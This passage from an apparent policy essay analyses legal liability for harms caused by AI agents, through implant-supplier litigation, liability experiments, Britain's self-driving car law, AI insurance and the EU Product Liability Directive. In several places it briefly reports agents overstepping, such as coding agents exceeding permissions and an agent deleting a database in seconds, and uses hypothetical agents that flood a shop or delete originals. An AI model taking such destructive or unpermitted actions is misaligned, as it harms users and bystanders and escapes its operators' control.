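Without any misuse defence, the developer adds the check, but careful customers pay $22 extra although they cause only $10 of harm. Some will decide the agent is no longer worth its price. If half of the careful customers leave, careless customers make up a larger share of the rest, and the extra charge rises to about $25, which may drive away more careful customers.

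The last rule avoids most of these problems. Once the developer has added the check, it can reclaim an average of $40 a year from each careless customer, the difference between the $50 and the $10. Careful customers pay $18, which covers $10 for their own harm and $8 for the check. Careless customers pay $58 and can save $40 by reviewing their payments. If the developer could reclaim the money without adding the check, it would again save $8 by leaving it out.

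The rule works only with good records of who was careless, and customers without money can't pay their share, which would be added back to the price. Carelessness is easier to track with agents than with bottles or most cars, because a provider can often see from its logs which customers have turned off approvals or ignored repeated warnings. The provider could charge those customers more before anyone gets hurt, much as an insurer could have done with a driver who had 23 lockouts in three months.

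## Medical implants in the 1990s: what happened when suppliers were made to pay

A company that has to pay for accidents may spend more on preventing them, as the arguments so far mostly assume, or it may stop selling to the customers who might cause them. In the early 1990s, after patients sued them over medical implants, several American plastics makers stopped selling to the companies that made the implants.

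### The jaw implants and DuPont

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its product in 1983, and surgeons liked it. Several years later surgeons noticed that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. In January 1990 the FDA advised Vitek to warn surgeons to stop using the implants, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy.

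The patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a plastic for the implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports 651 lawsuits. Each implant contained five cents' worth of the plastic, which had earned DuPont a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million, or more than $60,000 per lawsuit. In the same period, women with silicone breast implants sued the companies that had supplied the silicone.

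By one estimate, suppliers earned only 0.005% as much from selling plastics for implants as they did from other industries. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992, and DuPont announced in January 1993 that it would do the same within about a year. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded indemnities, and proof that the customer had enough insurance or assets to honour them. The withdrawals affected all sorts of implants, including pacemakers and heart valves.

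A supplier could have raised its price instead of leaving. Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show why this may not be enough to keep it in the market. Suppose implant makers would pay anything from $0 to $100 for a unit of plastic, spread evenly over that range, and the plastic costs almost nothing to make. A supplier without competitors charges $50, and half of the makers buy. If the supplier also expects $50 of liability per unit, its most profitable price is $75, and only a quarter buy. Once the expected liability reaches $100, the supplier can't make a profit at any price the makers would pay, so it leaves the market.

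### The fall in implant patents

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They used 46,645 American patents applied for between 1985 and 1995, which the patent office had sorted into 2,696 narrow classes. They counted a class as an implant class if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures themselves could have discouraged inventors in those fields.

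The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. After that, the average implant class produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 it would have produced if it had kept pace with other devices, a fall of 36%. The gap widened through 1995 as more suppliers left.

To test whether the fall in patenting came from patients' fear of implants or implant makers' own fear of being sued, Galasso and Luo compared American firms with foreign ones, which faced the same patients and courts when they sold in the United States but could get materials more easily abroad. Implant patenting by American firms fell significantly even compared with patenting by foreign firms. The number of implant operations also did not fall noticeably compared with other procedures. This is good evidence that the loss of suppliers mattered, though it was not necessarily the only cause.

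Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also fell, by about half in the comparison Galasso and Luo prefer. The suppliers' patenting in plastics did not fall significantly, even at DuPont. The published 2022 version confirms both patent results. The loss of innovation therefore occurred among the suppliers' customers, although the lawsuits targeted the suppliers.

Galasso and Luo roughly estimate that patients, hospitals and device makers lost at least $4.1 billion a year. They stress that this doesn't fully account for the injuries that the missing devices might have caused. Patent counts don't measure those injuries either. The fall included the most-cited patents, which suggests that some valuable inventions were lost, but surgeons had considered Vitek's implant the best available before it was found to harm patients.

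### How Congress protected the suppliers

In July 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which President Clinton signed in August. Under this law, a supplier of raw materials or parts is not liable for harm from an implant unless one of these conditions applies:

- It also made or sold the implant.
- It delivered material that did not meet the contract or the agreed specifications, and this caused the harm.
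- Its negligence or intentional wrongdoing caused the harm, and the patient is unlikely to recover the full damages from the other defendants. In that case a court can bring the supplier back into the lawsuit after a judgment against the manufacturer. It can also do so if the supplier's wrongdoing should reduce what the manufacturer owes.

The third condition resembles Hay and Spier's residual liability, except that the supplier must have been at fault. If the manufacturer is bankrupt and the supplier was careful, the patient gets nothing.

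The procedure was probably as important to suppliers as these conditions. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss the case at the start, before the expensive exchange of documents. In *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, Clinton (1998) wrote that suppliers had never been found liable but feared the cost of defending themselves. According to the Act, they had been found liable "very rarely", but either way damages did not drive them out of the market.

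Implant patenting began to recover soon after the Act and returned to its earlier level, relative to other devices, within four or five years. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because device makers had also found new materials and offered suppliers better indemnities. Patenting did not then rise above that level, so the inventions missing from the 1990s were probably lost rather than delayed.

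### Liability can also encourage innovation

The two large studies of this question before the implant study found the opposite. As Galasso and Luo recount, Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large American firms that spent more on liability insurance also spent more on research. This is only a correlation, and firms with new and risky products may need more of both. In 2017 Galasso and Luo found that medical-device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Their explanation is that doctors who expect to pay for injuries want devices that prevent them.

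The newest evidence is mixed. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) examines what leading device companies did after lawsuits over their products. The sued companies and their competitors became less likely to introduce new products in the categories involved. But other categories were unaffected, and the sued companies' patenting did not slow down.

Liability may therefore discourage some innovation while encouraging innovation in safety. The second effect matters more for alignment effort, since a better way to train agents against side effects is an innovation in safety. The lawsuits against DuPont could not have encouraged it to innovate in safety, because it didn't design implants.

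### Are model developers like DuPont?

Galasso and Luo expect the same problem where large suppliers serve many industries, their customers are often small enough to go bankrupt, and the harm is hard to predict. They name AI as a natural example. A developer that had to pay for every deployer's accidents might refuse to serve a start-up that builds agents for clinics, or demand an indemnity that only a large company could honour.

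Being large would not necessarily protect a company, however. Large device makers as a group reduced their implant patenting by about 38%, compared with about 21% for small ones. The six device makers with the most patents reduced theirs by about 18%, less than the others, perhaps because they could offer suppliers better guarantees.

The main difference between DuPont and an AI developer is that DuPont could not change how an implant behaved. It sold a general-purpose material, and Vitek decided what to make from it. Congress protected suppliers partly because they do not design, produce or test the finished device. That reason doesn't apply to an AI developer, whose training affects whether an agent deletes a database or asks first. A company that sells computer chips to AI developers is a closer counterpart to DuPont.

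A hypothetical developer earns $200,000 a year from agents for dental clinics and expects to pay $300,000 a year in damages for their side effects. If it cannot reduce the side effects, it leaves the market, as DuPont did. If $60,000 a year of extra training would cut the damages to $80,000, it pays for the training, stays in the market and keeps $60,000. But if the training would cut the damages only to $180,000, the developer would lose $40,000 a year by staying, so it would leave unless it could charge the clinics more.

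Leaving the market would also cost a developer more than it cost DuPont, because agents are among a developer's main products and implants brought DuPont almost no revenue. A developer might still stop serving a small, risky group of customers, but it could hardly stop selling agents altogether.

The cost of defending lawsuits is a closer parallel. Under negligence law, a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution may still have to spend millions proving it. This is an argument for deciding quickly and cheaply who is liable, which some American safe harbour proposals are meant to allow. It is a weaker argument for exempting developers from liability, since that would also remove their reason to train agents better.

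### Laboratory experiments on care

Economists can rarely observe how much care a company takes, so some have run experiments on the question with students and small sums of money. The experiments described here did not involve AI.

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany. The students first did sums to earn their money, and the 180 who did best went on to the main experiment. Each round had a 5% chance of an accident that would make another student lose all their money. The player had 40 units and could pay one to reduce the chance to 1%. The victim had 30 units to lose in half of the sessions, which the player could always pay for, and 50 in the other half, which the player could never pay for in full.

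According to the theory, players who care only about their own money never pay for prevention without liability and always pay for it under either liability rule. The table shows how often they actually did:

| Rule | Predicted | Players could pay for all the harm | Players could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 100% | 69% | 72% |

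Overall, players paid for prevention 50% of the time without liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under negligence. Both rules had a significant effect, and the difference between them was too small to be meaningful. But the effect was far smaller than the theory predicts, because many players paid for prevention without the threat of liability and others didn't pay even with it. Without liability, players who described themselves as more selfish paid for prevention less often. This difference disappeared under both liability rules, so liability seems to have worked mainly on the more selfish players.

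The experiment did not really test whether judgment-proof companies take as much care as others, though its results might suggest that they do. Under strict liability, prevention pays for itself if a player has at least 25 units to lose, because reducing the risk by four percentage points then saves at least one unit on average. The players always had at least 35. A start-up whose assets cover only a small fraction of the possible harm is in a very different position. Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, studied pairs of firms that cause harm together, which is closer to the situation of a developer and a deployer. In their laboratory experiment, firms that could not pay their share spent too little on safety.

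An earlier experiment did find a difference between the two rules. In *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990), players chose among many levels of care instead of two, and no real person lost money in an accident. Angelova and colleagues report that under negligence, players kept to the legal standard over 35 rounds if it was at the ideal level or not too far above it. Under strict liability, they spent too much on care at first and too little towards the end.

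This counts in favour of negligence, because people know what to do when the standard is clear, whereas under strict liability they have to work it out. But the players knew exactly what the standard was, and no court has yet set one for alignment training. Developers would have to guess both what the standard will be and whether they have met it.

Who receives the money may also matter. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) reports an experiment with 308 participants, half of whom could cause an accident that cost another participant 300 points. Those who could cause an accident could spend points on care to reduce its probability, from 100% if they spent nothing to 20% if they spent the maximum of 240. After an accident, some had to pay the victim 270 points, and others had to pay the same amount as a fine, which went to charity. Those who had to pay the victim spent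 about 25% more on care. In a 2023 version with further experiments, Baumann and colleagues limit this finding to fines that pay for a good cause.

If companies behaved like the students, the fines California wants from OpenAI would do less for safety than equal damages paid to Hugging Face. But that is doubtful, because a student may feel guilty about a victim in the same room, while a company's finance department will probably treat a dollar of fines like a dollar of damages. For the same reason, the care students took without any liability is weak evidence of how companies would behave, particularly where competitors can save money by taking less care.

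### Field evidence on safety: small aircraft and childbirth

In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the probability of an accident then fell by about 13.6%. If liability had only made aircraft safer, ending it would not have reduced accidents. Owners retired old aircraft and flew less at night, and pilots filed more flight plans. They seem to have become more careful once they or their families could no longer claim compensation from the manufacturer.

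This supports the concern that users take less care if developers pay for everything. But it provides little evidence about how liability affects a manufacturer's own precautions, because these aircraft had left the factory long before. A developer can still change an agent after customers have started using it, so ending the developer's liability would remove an incentive to take precautions that the makers of old aircraft hardly had.

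Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod's *First Do No Harm?* (2008) is more informative about the people who can prevent the harm. It uses American birth records from 1989 to 2001 to study changes in state malpractice law. Complications of labour became more common after states capped damages for pain and suffering, which reduced what careless doctors could expect to pay. They became less common after states restricted joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. That rule had let patients collect most of the money from a rich hospital, so restricting it meant that doctors could expect to pay more of the damages for their own mistakes.

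The second result applies to agents because a careless deployer has less reason to limit an agent's permissions if victims can always collect full damages from a rich developer.

### What this implies for alignment effort

None of these studies measured alignment effort, so the case that liability increases it is indirect. The childbirth study and the experiments suggest that people take more care when they pay for harm they can prevent. Developers can prevent many side effects, so some liability would probably make them spend more on alignment. The experiments give no reason to expect a response as large as the theory predicts, and nobody can estimate a developer's training budget from a student's choice to spend one unit.

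The effect would be difficult to measure directly because developers do not publish comparable figures for what they spend on alignment, and much of that work also makes a model more useful. Qu and colleagues tested how often coding agents overstep at a single point in time. Researchers could run similar tests on agents before and after a new liability law, but models would also improve for other reasons in the meantime.

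Researchers would also lack a good comparison group. Galasso and Luo could compare American implant makers with foreign ones that still had suppliers, but an AI developer usually trains one model for customers everywhere. If California made developers liable, the extra training would also reach users in Texas and Germany. Researchers could more easily see whether developers were withdrawing from risky customers, because those customers would complain, as the implant makers did to Congress.

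## Britain's self-driving car law: the insurer pays first

The patients who sued over Vitek's jaw implants faced a bankrupt manufacturer and a supplier that fought them for ten years. Under Britain's self-driving car law, an insurer instead compensates the victim first, then tries to recover the money from whichever company was responsible.

### The two Acts

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the damage. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. In effect, the insurer is strictly liable. A car counts as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it, so Tesla's Autopilot would not qualify.

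Damage means death, injury and harm to property other than the car itself. The policy can't exclude these claims, with two exceptions for neglected or altered software. Once the insurer has settled with the victim, section 5 lets it claim from anyone else liable to the victim.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with safety and criminal law. The government must authorise a car before it may drive itself, and each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal for as long as it is in use. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances, which reduces the risk that it will be unable to pay damages. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits even a traffic infraction.

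The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. The Act's exceptions cover things the user can still control. The protection ends if she doesn't take over within a set period after the car asks her to. It also doesn't apply if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to, and she must still be fit to drive.

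### One crash, from victim to maker

Suppose Helen owns a car that can drive itself on motorways. It changes lanes and hits a motorcyclist, Tom, whose injuries are valued at £200,000. Helen breaks her wrist, an injury valued at £10,000.

Helen's insurer first has to find out whether the car was driving itself. She may not know exactly when she switched the system on, and she wasn't watching the road, so the insurer needs the car's records. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains how the outcome depends on them. If the system was off, this is an ordinary accident. The insurer pays Tom because Helen is liable to him, and she loses any no-claims discount and usually gets nothing for her injured wrist. If the system was on, the insurer pays both Tom and Helen.

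| What happened | Tom receives | Helen receives | Who may owe the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System off, Helen careless | £200,000 | Nothing | Nobody |
| System on, software at fault | £200,000 | £10,000 | The maker |
| The same, but Tom was 25% to blame | £150,000 | £10,000 | The maker |
| System on, crash caused by a safety update Helen knew about and skipped | £200,000 | Possibly nothing | Helen, as far as her policy allows |

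The last row is close to the rule suggested earlier for Andrew Bird and his pilates class.

The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker, but only through whatever claim Tom would have had. It must prove that the maker was negligent or that the car was defective under Britain's product liability law. If it can't, it bears the loss, and car owners pay for it through their premiums.

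An insurer is still much better placed to bring this claim than Tom. Say it costs £300,000 to investigate a fault in the lane-changing software and take the maker to court. No victim would spend that to recover £200,000. An insurer that has paid 30 such claims has £6 million at stake and needs only one investigation.

### What the scheme does to the maker's incentives

If insurers often fail to recover their money, the maker pays for only part of the harm its cars cause. Suppose a car model causes £100 of harm per car each year, and better software costing £50 would cut this to £20. If insurers recover half of what they pay out, the software would save the maker £40, which is less than it costs, so on this basis the maker has no reason to buy it.

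But the premium has to cover the other half. The better software cuts the premium from £50 to £10, and a buyer who sees this will pay up to £40 more for the car. The maker gains £80 in total, so it buys the software. As long as insurers charge each model according to its risk, the maker has the right incentive whatever share the insurers recover in court.

The premium also helps buyers like Helen, who can't judge how safe lane-changing software is but can compare two insurance quotes. However, insurers learn from accidents, so they may price a new model badly for a year or two.

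Insurers need data to price cover for each model accurately, and the government has not decided how much they will get. Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* describes a dispute over whether insurers should see only whether the self-driving system was on or also much fuller records of how the car behaved. Manufacturers worry about trade secrets. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that designed much of the scheme, wanted companies to keep the basic records for 39 months, three months longer than a victim usually has to sue. The Department for Transport is considering this, along with a duty to share data with insurers.

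Regulators also get information from the companies themselves. Under the 2024 Act, a company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it must provide, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies as a result. The threat of prosecution gives developers a strong reason not to hide risks, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability makes them do so.

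The Act may also help people with losses that negligence law doesn't cover. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the government can order a company that has broken the rules to make amends to road users for loss, damage or "inconvenience". A delivery driver who lost a day's work in the queue behind Tom's crash couldn't get anything from Helen's insurer, but might get something through such an order.

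### An untested law

None of this has been tried on a crash in a car authorised under the 2024 Act, because no car has been authorised yet. The insurance rules came into force in April 2021, but the government can't authorise a car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The transport minister, Simon Lightwood, published a draft in June and said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that it would go to Parliament in 2027. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of that year.

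One part of the law is already in force. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers without a driver. Uber and the British company Wayve began selling rides in London on 3 September, but under an ordinary private-hire licence, which requires a driver who is legally responsible throughout the journey. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported that no company had completed even the first stage of the new permit process in London. The cars still had drivers on 1 November, according to *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (EconoTimes, 2026).

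### Waymo

American cities already have driverless taxis, and the largest operator, Waymo, has a simpler arrangement in which it both develops the driving system and runs the service. The passenger sits in the back and pays nothing if the car hits someone. He has no duty to watch the road, so Waymo can't blame him for looking at his phone, as Tesla did with a customer. Victims generally still have to prove fault or a defect, but they have one obvious company to claim from.

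Waymo's cars are also much safer than human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that they had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes, with the largest gaps for pedestrians and cyclists. Together, the figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

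These are the company's own calculations, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee doubts that results from American cities will carry over to London's more complicated streets. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that Waymo crashes less often in the American cities.

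Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers can't show that the cars are safe because Waymo is liable, since human drivers are liable for their crashes too. But Waymo's software doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted, and its cars have sensors pointing in every direction. To learn what liability contributed, we would have to compare Waymo with a similar company that did not have to pay for its crashes.

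Waymo has other strong reasons to be careful. Its rival Cruise lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business a little over a year later. A robotaxi company probably worries more about losing its whole business than about paying damages for one accident.

Waymo's record is some evidence against the fear that liable companies will leave the market, as DuPont did. Waymo can't pass the blame to its customers, yet its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles. Unlike DuPont, it can reduce what it owes by making its product safer, and so can an AI developer.

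### Could the scheme work for software agents?

The same rule could work almost unchanged for some accidents involving AI agents. When the heating agent floods the shop next door, the building-software firm's insurer could pay the shopkeeper $100,000 and then claim from the model's developer. The shopkeeper would not have to find out whether the model, the permissions or the property manager's instructions were at fault.

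However, three features of the British scheme would be missing in most cases where AI agents cause harm. The first is compulsory insurance. British drivers have had to insure themselves against injuring others since 1930, and a victim can use the number plate to find the insurer. No comparable law covers AI agents in general, and a person harmed by one may not know that an agent was involved.

Cars also mostly cause injury and property damage, which the 2018 Act covers. A fraud victim, or the driver in the coffee example, has suffered neither. A law for agents would have to cover some financial losses, and insurers would want a clear limit on which ones.

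Finally, before anyone relies on a self-driving car, the government checks it and specifies the roads and conditions in which it may drive itself. That makes it fair to tell Helen that she can stop watching. Nobody has certified that an office agent can safely handle a mailbox unsupervised. Doing so would be hard because the agent might meet almost any kind of request, while a motorway has a fairly limited set of dangers.

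### Tying responsibility to autonomy

The European think tank interface has tried to apply the law's main idea to AI agents without the authorisation. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), which it wrote in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, sorts agents into five levels based on how wide a range of tasks they handle, whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act, and how freely they can reach outside systems. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user bears most of the liability. At level 5, it pursues open-ended goals with little supervision, and most of the liability moves to the developers. Interface counts whoever builds the software around the model as a developer too.

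The brief is less clear about the middle levels. Its summary says that responsibility begins to move at level 3, but its main text still treats the user of a level 3 agent as in charge. The brief also suggests that strict liability may suit level 5 agents, and perhaps some at level 4.

The proposal is attractive because it matches liability to control. Users can prevent a bad payment if they approve each one, but not if they give the agent a goal and leave it to run unattended. Interface also expects developers to respond by building in more control, such as asking users to approve financial transactions, because developers would face less liability for an agent at a lower level.

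That response could easily go wrong, because the easiest way to move an agent down a level is to add approval requests, which many users don't read, as described earlier. A developer could add twenty requests a day, call the user "in charge" and stop paying for accidents that training the agent better would have prevented. Britain's law avoids this problem because a car that needs supervision doesn't count as self-driving. Courts using autonomy levels would have to look at how much control users exercise in practice.

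The opposite danger is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Interface recognises that people might carelessly use the most autonomous agents because they expect to be "off the hook". It would keep users responsible for choosing a suitable agent and overseeing it as well as they can. This is sensible, but it makes the agent's level of autonomy only a starting point for assigning responsibility. Bird and Alice used agents with roughly the same autonomy to book a class, but the difference was that Bird had received a warning.

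The levels also leave out anyone who is neither developer nor user. Railway could have saved PocketOS's database more easily than anyone else, but no measure of the agent's autonomy would have shown this.

### Insurance for AI agents

Interface also recommends that specialised insurers compensate victims promptly and then recover the money from those responsible, as with self-driving cars. This only works if insurers are willing to cover agents.

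Some insurers, by contrast, have been moving to exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. For policies that protect company directors and professional firms, W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. If a business connects an agent to its customers' mailboxes, its existing policy may therefore no longer cover what the agent does.

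Specialist insurance has begun to fill the gap. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The policy suits a chatbot that deteriorates after an update, but is less clearly suited to an agent that has always had a one in 10,000 chance of deleting a database, because that agent is still performing as assessed when it deletes one. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance to its own safety standard, and customers must pass an audit to show their agents meet it.

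Prices and limits usually depend on the customer and are rarely public. Buyers can't look up which models are cheap to insure, the way Helen could with cars, so premiums have done little so far to steer them towards safer models.

### When insurance leads to more care

Suppose a deployer's agents cause $50,000 of harm a year, and permission limits costing $10,000 would reduce this to $20,000. If the deployer is liable for the harm, it has a financial incentive to set the limits. But if an insurer covers all the harm for a fixed premium of $50,000, the limits save the deployer nothing, so it doesn't set them.

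If the premium falls to $20,000 once an auditor has confirmed the limits, the deployer saves $30,000 and sets them. If the insurer can't check the limits, it can make the deployer pay part of every loss. With a 40% share, the limits save the deployer $12,000, which is enough for it to set them, but with a 20% share they save only $6,000, and it doesn't.

An insurer can easily check permission limits but, like a court, will have more trouble judging how well a developer has trained its model. However, an insurer can base premiums on claims without understanding the training, which a court can't do. If it covers 10,000 deployments and those running one model cause twice as many claims per deployment as the rest, it can charge those deployers twice as much. Deployers would then have a reason to switch models, and developers would have a reason to spend more on alignment. But developers often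 replace their models, so deployers may be using a different version by the time the insurer has enough claims to compare.

### Why one flaw in many agents is hard to insure

Insurance works best when accidents happen independently. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an agent. It expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the accidents are unrelated, the chance of more than twenty claims is under 0.2%. The insurer can collect $10 million in premiums, hold another $10 million in reserve and almost always pay every claim.

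Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a flaw in it causes losses at all of them in the same year. The expected loss is still $10 million. But in the bad year the insurer owes $1 billion, so it needs $990 million in reserve. If investors charge 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must collect $49.5 million on top of the expected losses. The premium per business rises from about $10,500 to $59,500, although no business is more likely to suffer a loss than before.

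Few businesses would pay that. An insurer will more likely cap what it pays for any one model, or exclude failures that hit many customers at once. It can also insure customers who use different developers' models. If ten unrelated models have 100 customers each, one flaw costs the insurer $100 million instead of $1 billion. But a handful of companies supply most of the leading models and train them in similar ways, so some flaws may appear in several models at once.

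Self-driving cars have a milder version of this problem. A faulty update could reach every car of one model overnight, but each car would fail only when it encountered a situation the update handles badly, and the regulator can suspend the model's authorisation after the first few crashes. An AI agent can delete a company's data in nine seconds, and a thousand copies could do so before anyone reported the first case.

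Governments sometimes act as the insurer of last resort for losses of this size, as the United States does for terrorism. If a government did this for AI without charging riskier developers more, it would recreate the fixed-premium problem on a much larger scale. Developers would have less reason to look for flaws in their models, even though only they can fix a flaw for every customer at once.

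## The European Union's product liability law: strict liability for defective software

A British insurer that has paid for a self-driving car's crash must still prove carelessness or a defect to recover the money from the car's maker. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets victims claim directly from the maker of a defective product, and it counts almost all software as a product. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction made the start date a day earlier.

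A directive doesn't bind companies in a member state until that state has written it into national law. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August, according to Reed Smith, and Germany's parliament followed in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Others will miss the deadline. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November, but the proposed start date is 1 January 2027 (Riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). As of August, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

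### Who can be sued

Suppose a French firm sells a household agent under its own brand, and the agent runs on an American developer's model. Marta, who lives in Hamburg, asks it to delete the duplicates among her family photos. It deletes the originals too, and a specialist charges her €900 to recover them. If the agent was defective, she can claim from several companies:

- *The French firm, as the manufacturer.* It would count as one even if somebody else had built the agent, because it sells the agent under its own name.
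- *The American developer, as the maker of a defective component.* It owes nothing if it proves that the defect came from the French firm's design or instructions, such as the lack of an approval step.
- *An importer or authorised representative*, if the manufacturer is outside the EU. Distributors and some online marketplaces are liable only if they fail to name a responsible company in the EU, or their own supplier, within a month.
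- *Anyone who substantially modified the agent and then supplied it*, for example a retailer that retrained it. The retailer can escape by proving that the harm came from a part it hadn't changed. This is difficult with a model, because further training can affect behaviour that nobody meant to change.

Marta can collect the full €900 from any of the liable companies, which can then divide the cost among themselves under national law. The terms she accepted can't limit her claim, and national law can't cap it. But the French firm is allowed to promise a small software supplier that it won't reclaim damages from them. That protects the supplier from the kind of lawsuit that drove DuPont out of the implant market, but removes much of the supplier's reason to be careful.

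The directive may also cover some internal use, which American product liability law doesn't. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and the directive covers a product's first commercial use in the EU even if nobody has sold it. A developer that ran its agents only inside a Paris office could therefore be liable if they injured somebody.

### What makes software defective

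A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard protects bystanders as much as buyers, unlike the American test based on what consumers expect. Courts consider the product's design and instructions, the needs of its intended users, and how other connected products may affect it.

The law also considers reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse. One example in the recitals, which explain how to read the articles, is a machine operator who loses concentration. George McGee reaching for his phone while Autopilot steered would probably count as foreseeable misuse. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by "listing all conceivable side effects".

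The court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. An AI developer therefore gains little by arguing that it didn't foresee what its agent would do, though that argument could defeat a negligence claim.

But Marta still has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Liability is strict only in that she doesn't have to prove anyone was careless. If the court finds the agent was as safe as the public could expect, she gets nothing, even though it destroyed her photos.

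### An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks

Suppose the household agent carries out 100 million tasks a year and makes a mistake like this in one of every 10,000. A customer who gives it ten tasks a day would wait almost three years, on average, for the first mistake. The French firm could argue that nobody is entitled to expect better, especially if human assistants make more mistakes. Marta could answer that an agent asked to delete duplicates should never delete an original.

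Marta's claim would be difficult under American law too. Her agent is identical to the copies that worked, so she couldn't claim a manufacturing defect and would have to argue that the design they all share is defective. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that it may be impossible to identify a design defect in an AI system.

The directive doesn't use the American categories, so a court could infer the defect from what the agent did, without finding a flaw in the weights. It could then either treat each such mistake as a defect or set an acceptable failure rate. The choice matters for alignment effort. If each mistake costs €500 on average, the agent causes €5 million of harm a year. The developer can halve the failure rate for €2 million a year, and halve it again for another €1 million. For simplicity, assume that the developer bears whatever damages the court awards:

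| How the court defines a defect | Failure rate the developer chooses | Spending on training | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every such mistake | 1 in 40,000 | €3 million | €1.25 million | €4.25 million |
| More than 1 mistake in 20,000 tasks | 1 in 20,000 | €2 million | €2.5 million | €4.5 million |
| More than 1 mistake in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 10,000 | €0 | €5 million | €5 million |

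If the court sets an acceptable rate, the law works like negligence, and the result is only as good as the court's standard. The court would also have to measure the rate, which is difficult when tests give conflicting results, as they do for OpenHands.

For plain mistakes like Marta's, the directive's text supports the first reading. A court must presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use caused the damage, and the recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. The presumption applies however rarely such bottles explode. The failure rate should matter more where even a very good product will sometimes make a wrong decision. A self-driving car that brakes too late in one emergency may still crash far less often than a human driver, so it is hard to argue that the car is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

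There is no case law on this yet. Nicolas expects that courts will have to decide which software faults justify compensation, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) expects disputes over how to prove a defect in complex, adaptive systems. The recitals allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts apply this to software, one victim's successful claim could help everyone else harmed by the same version of an agent.

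### Getting evidence from the company

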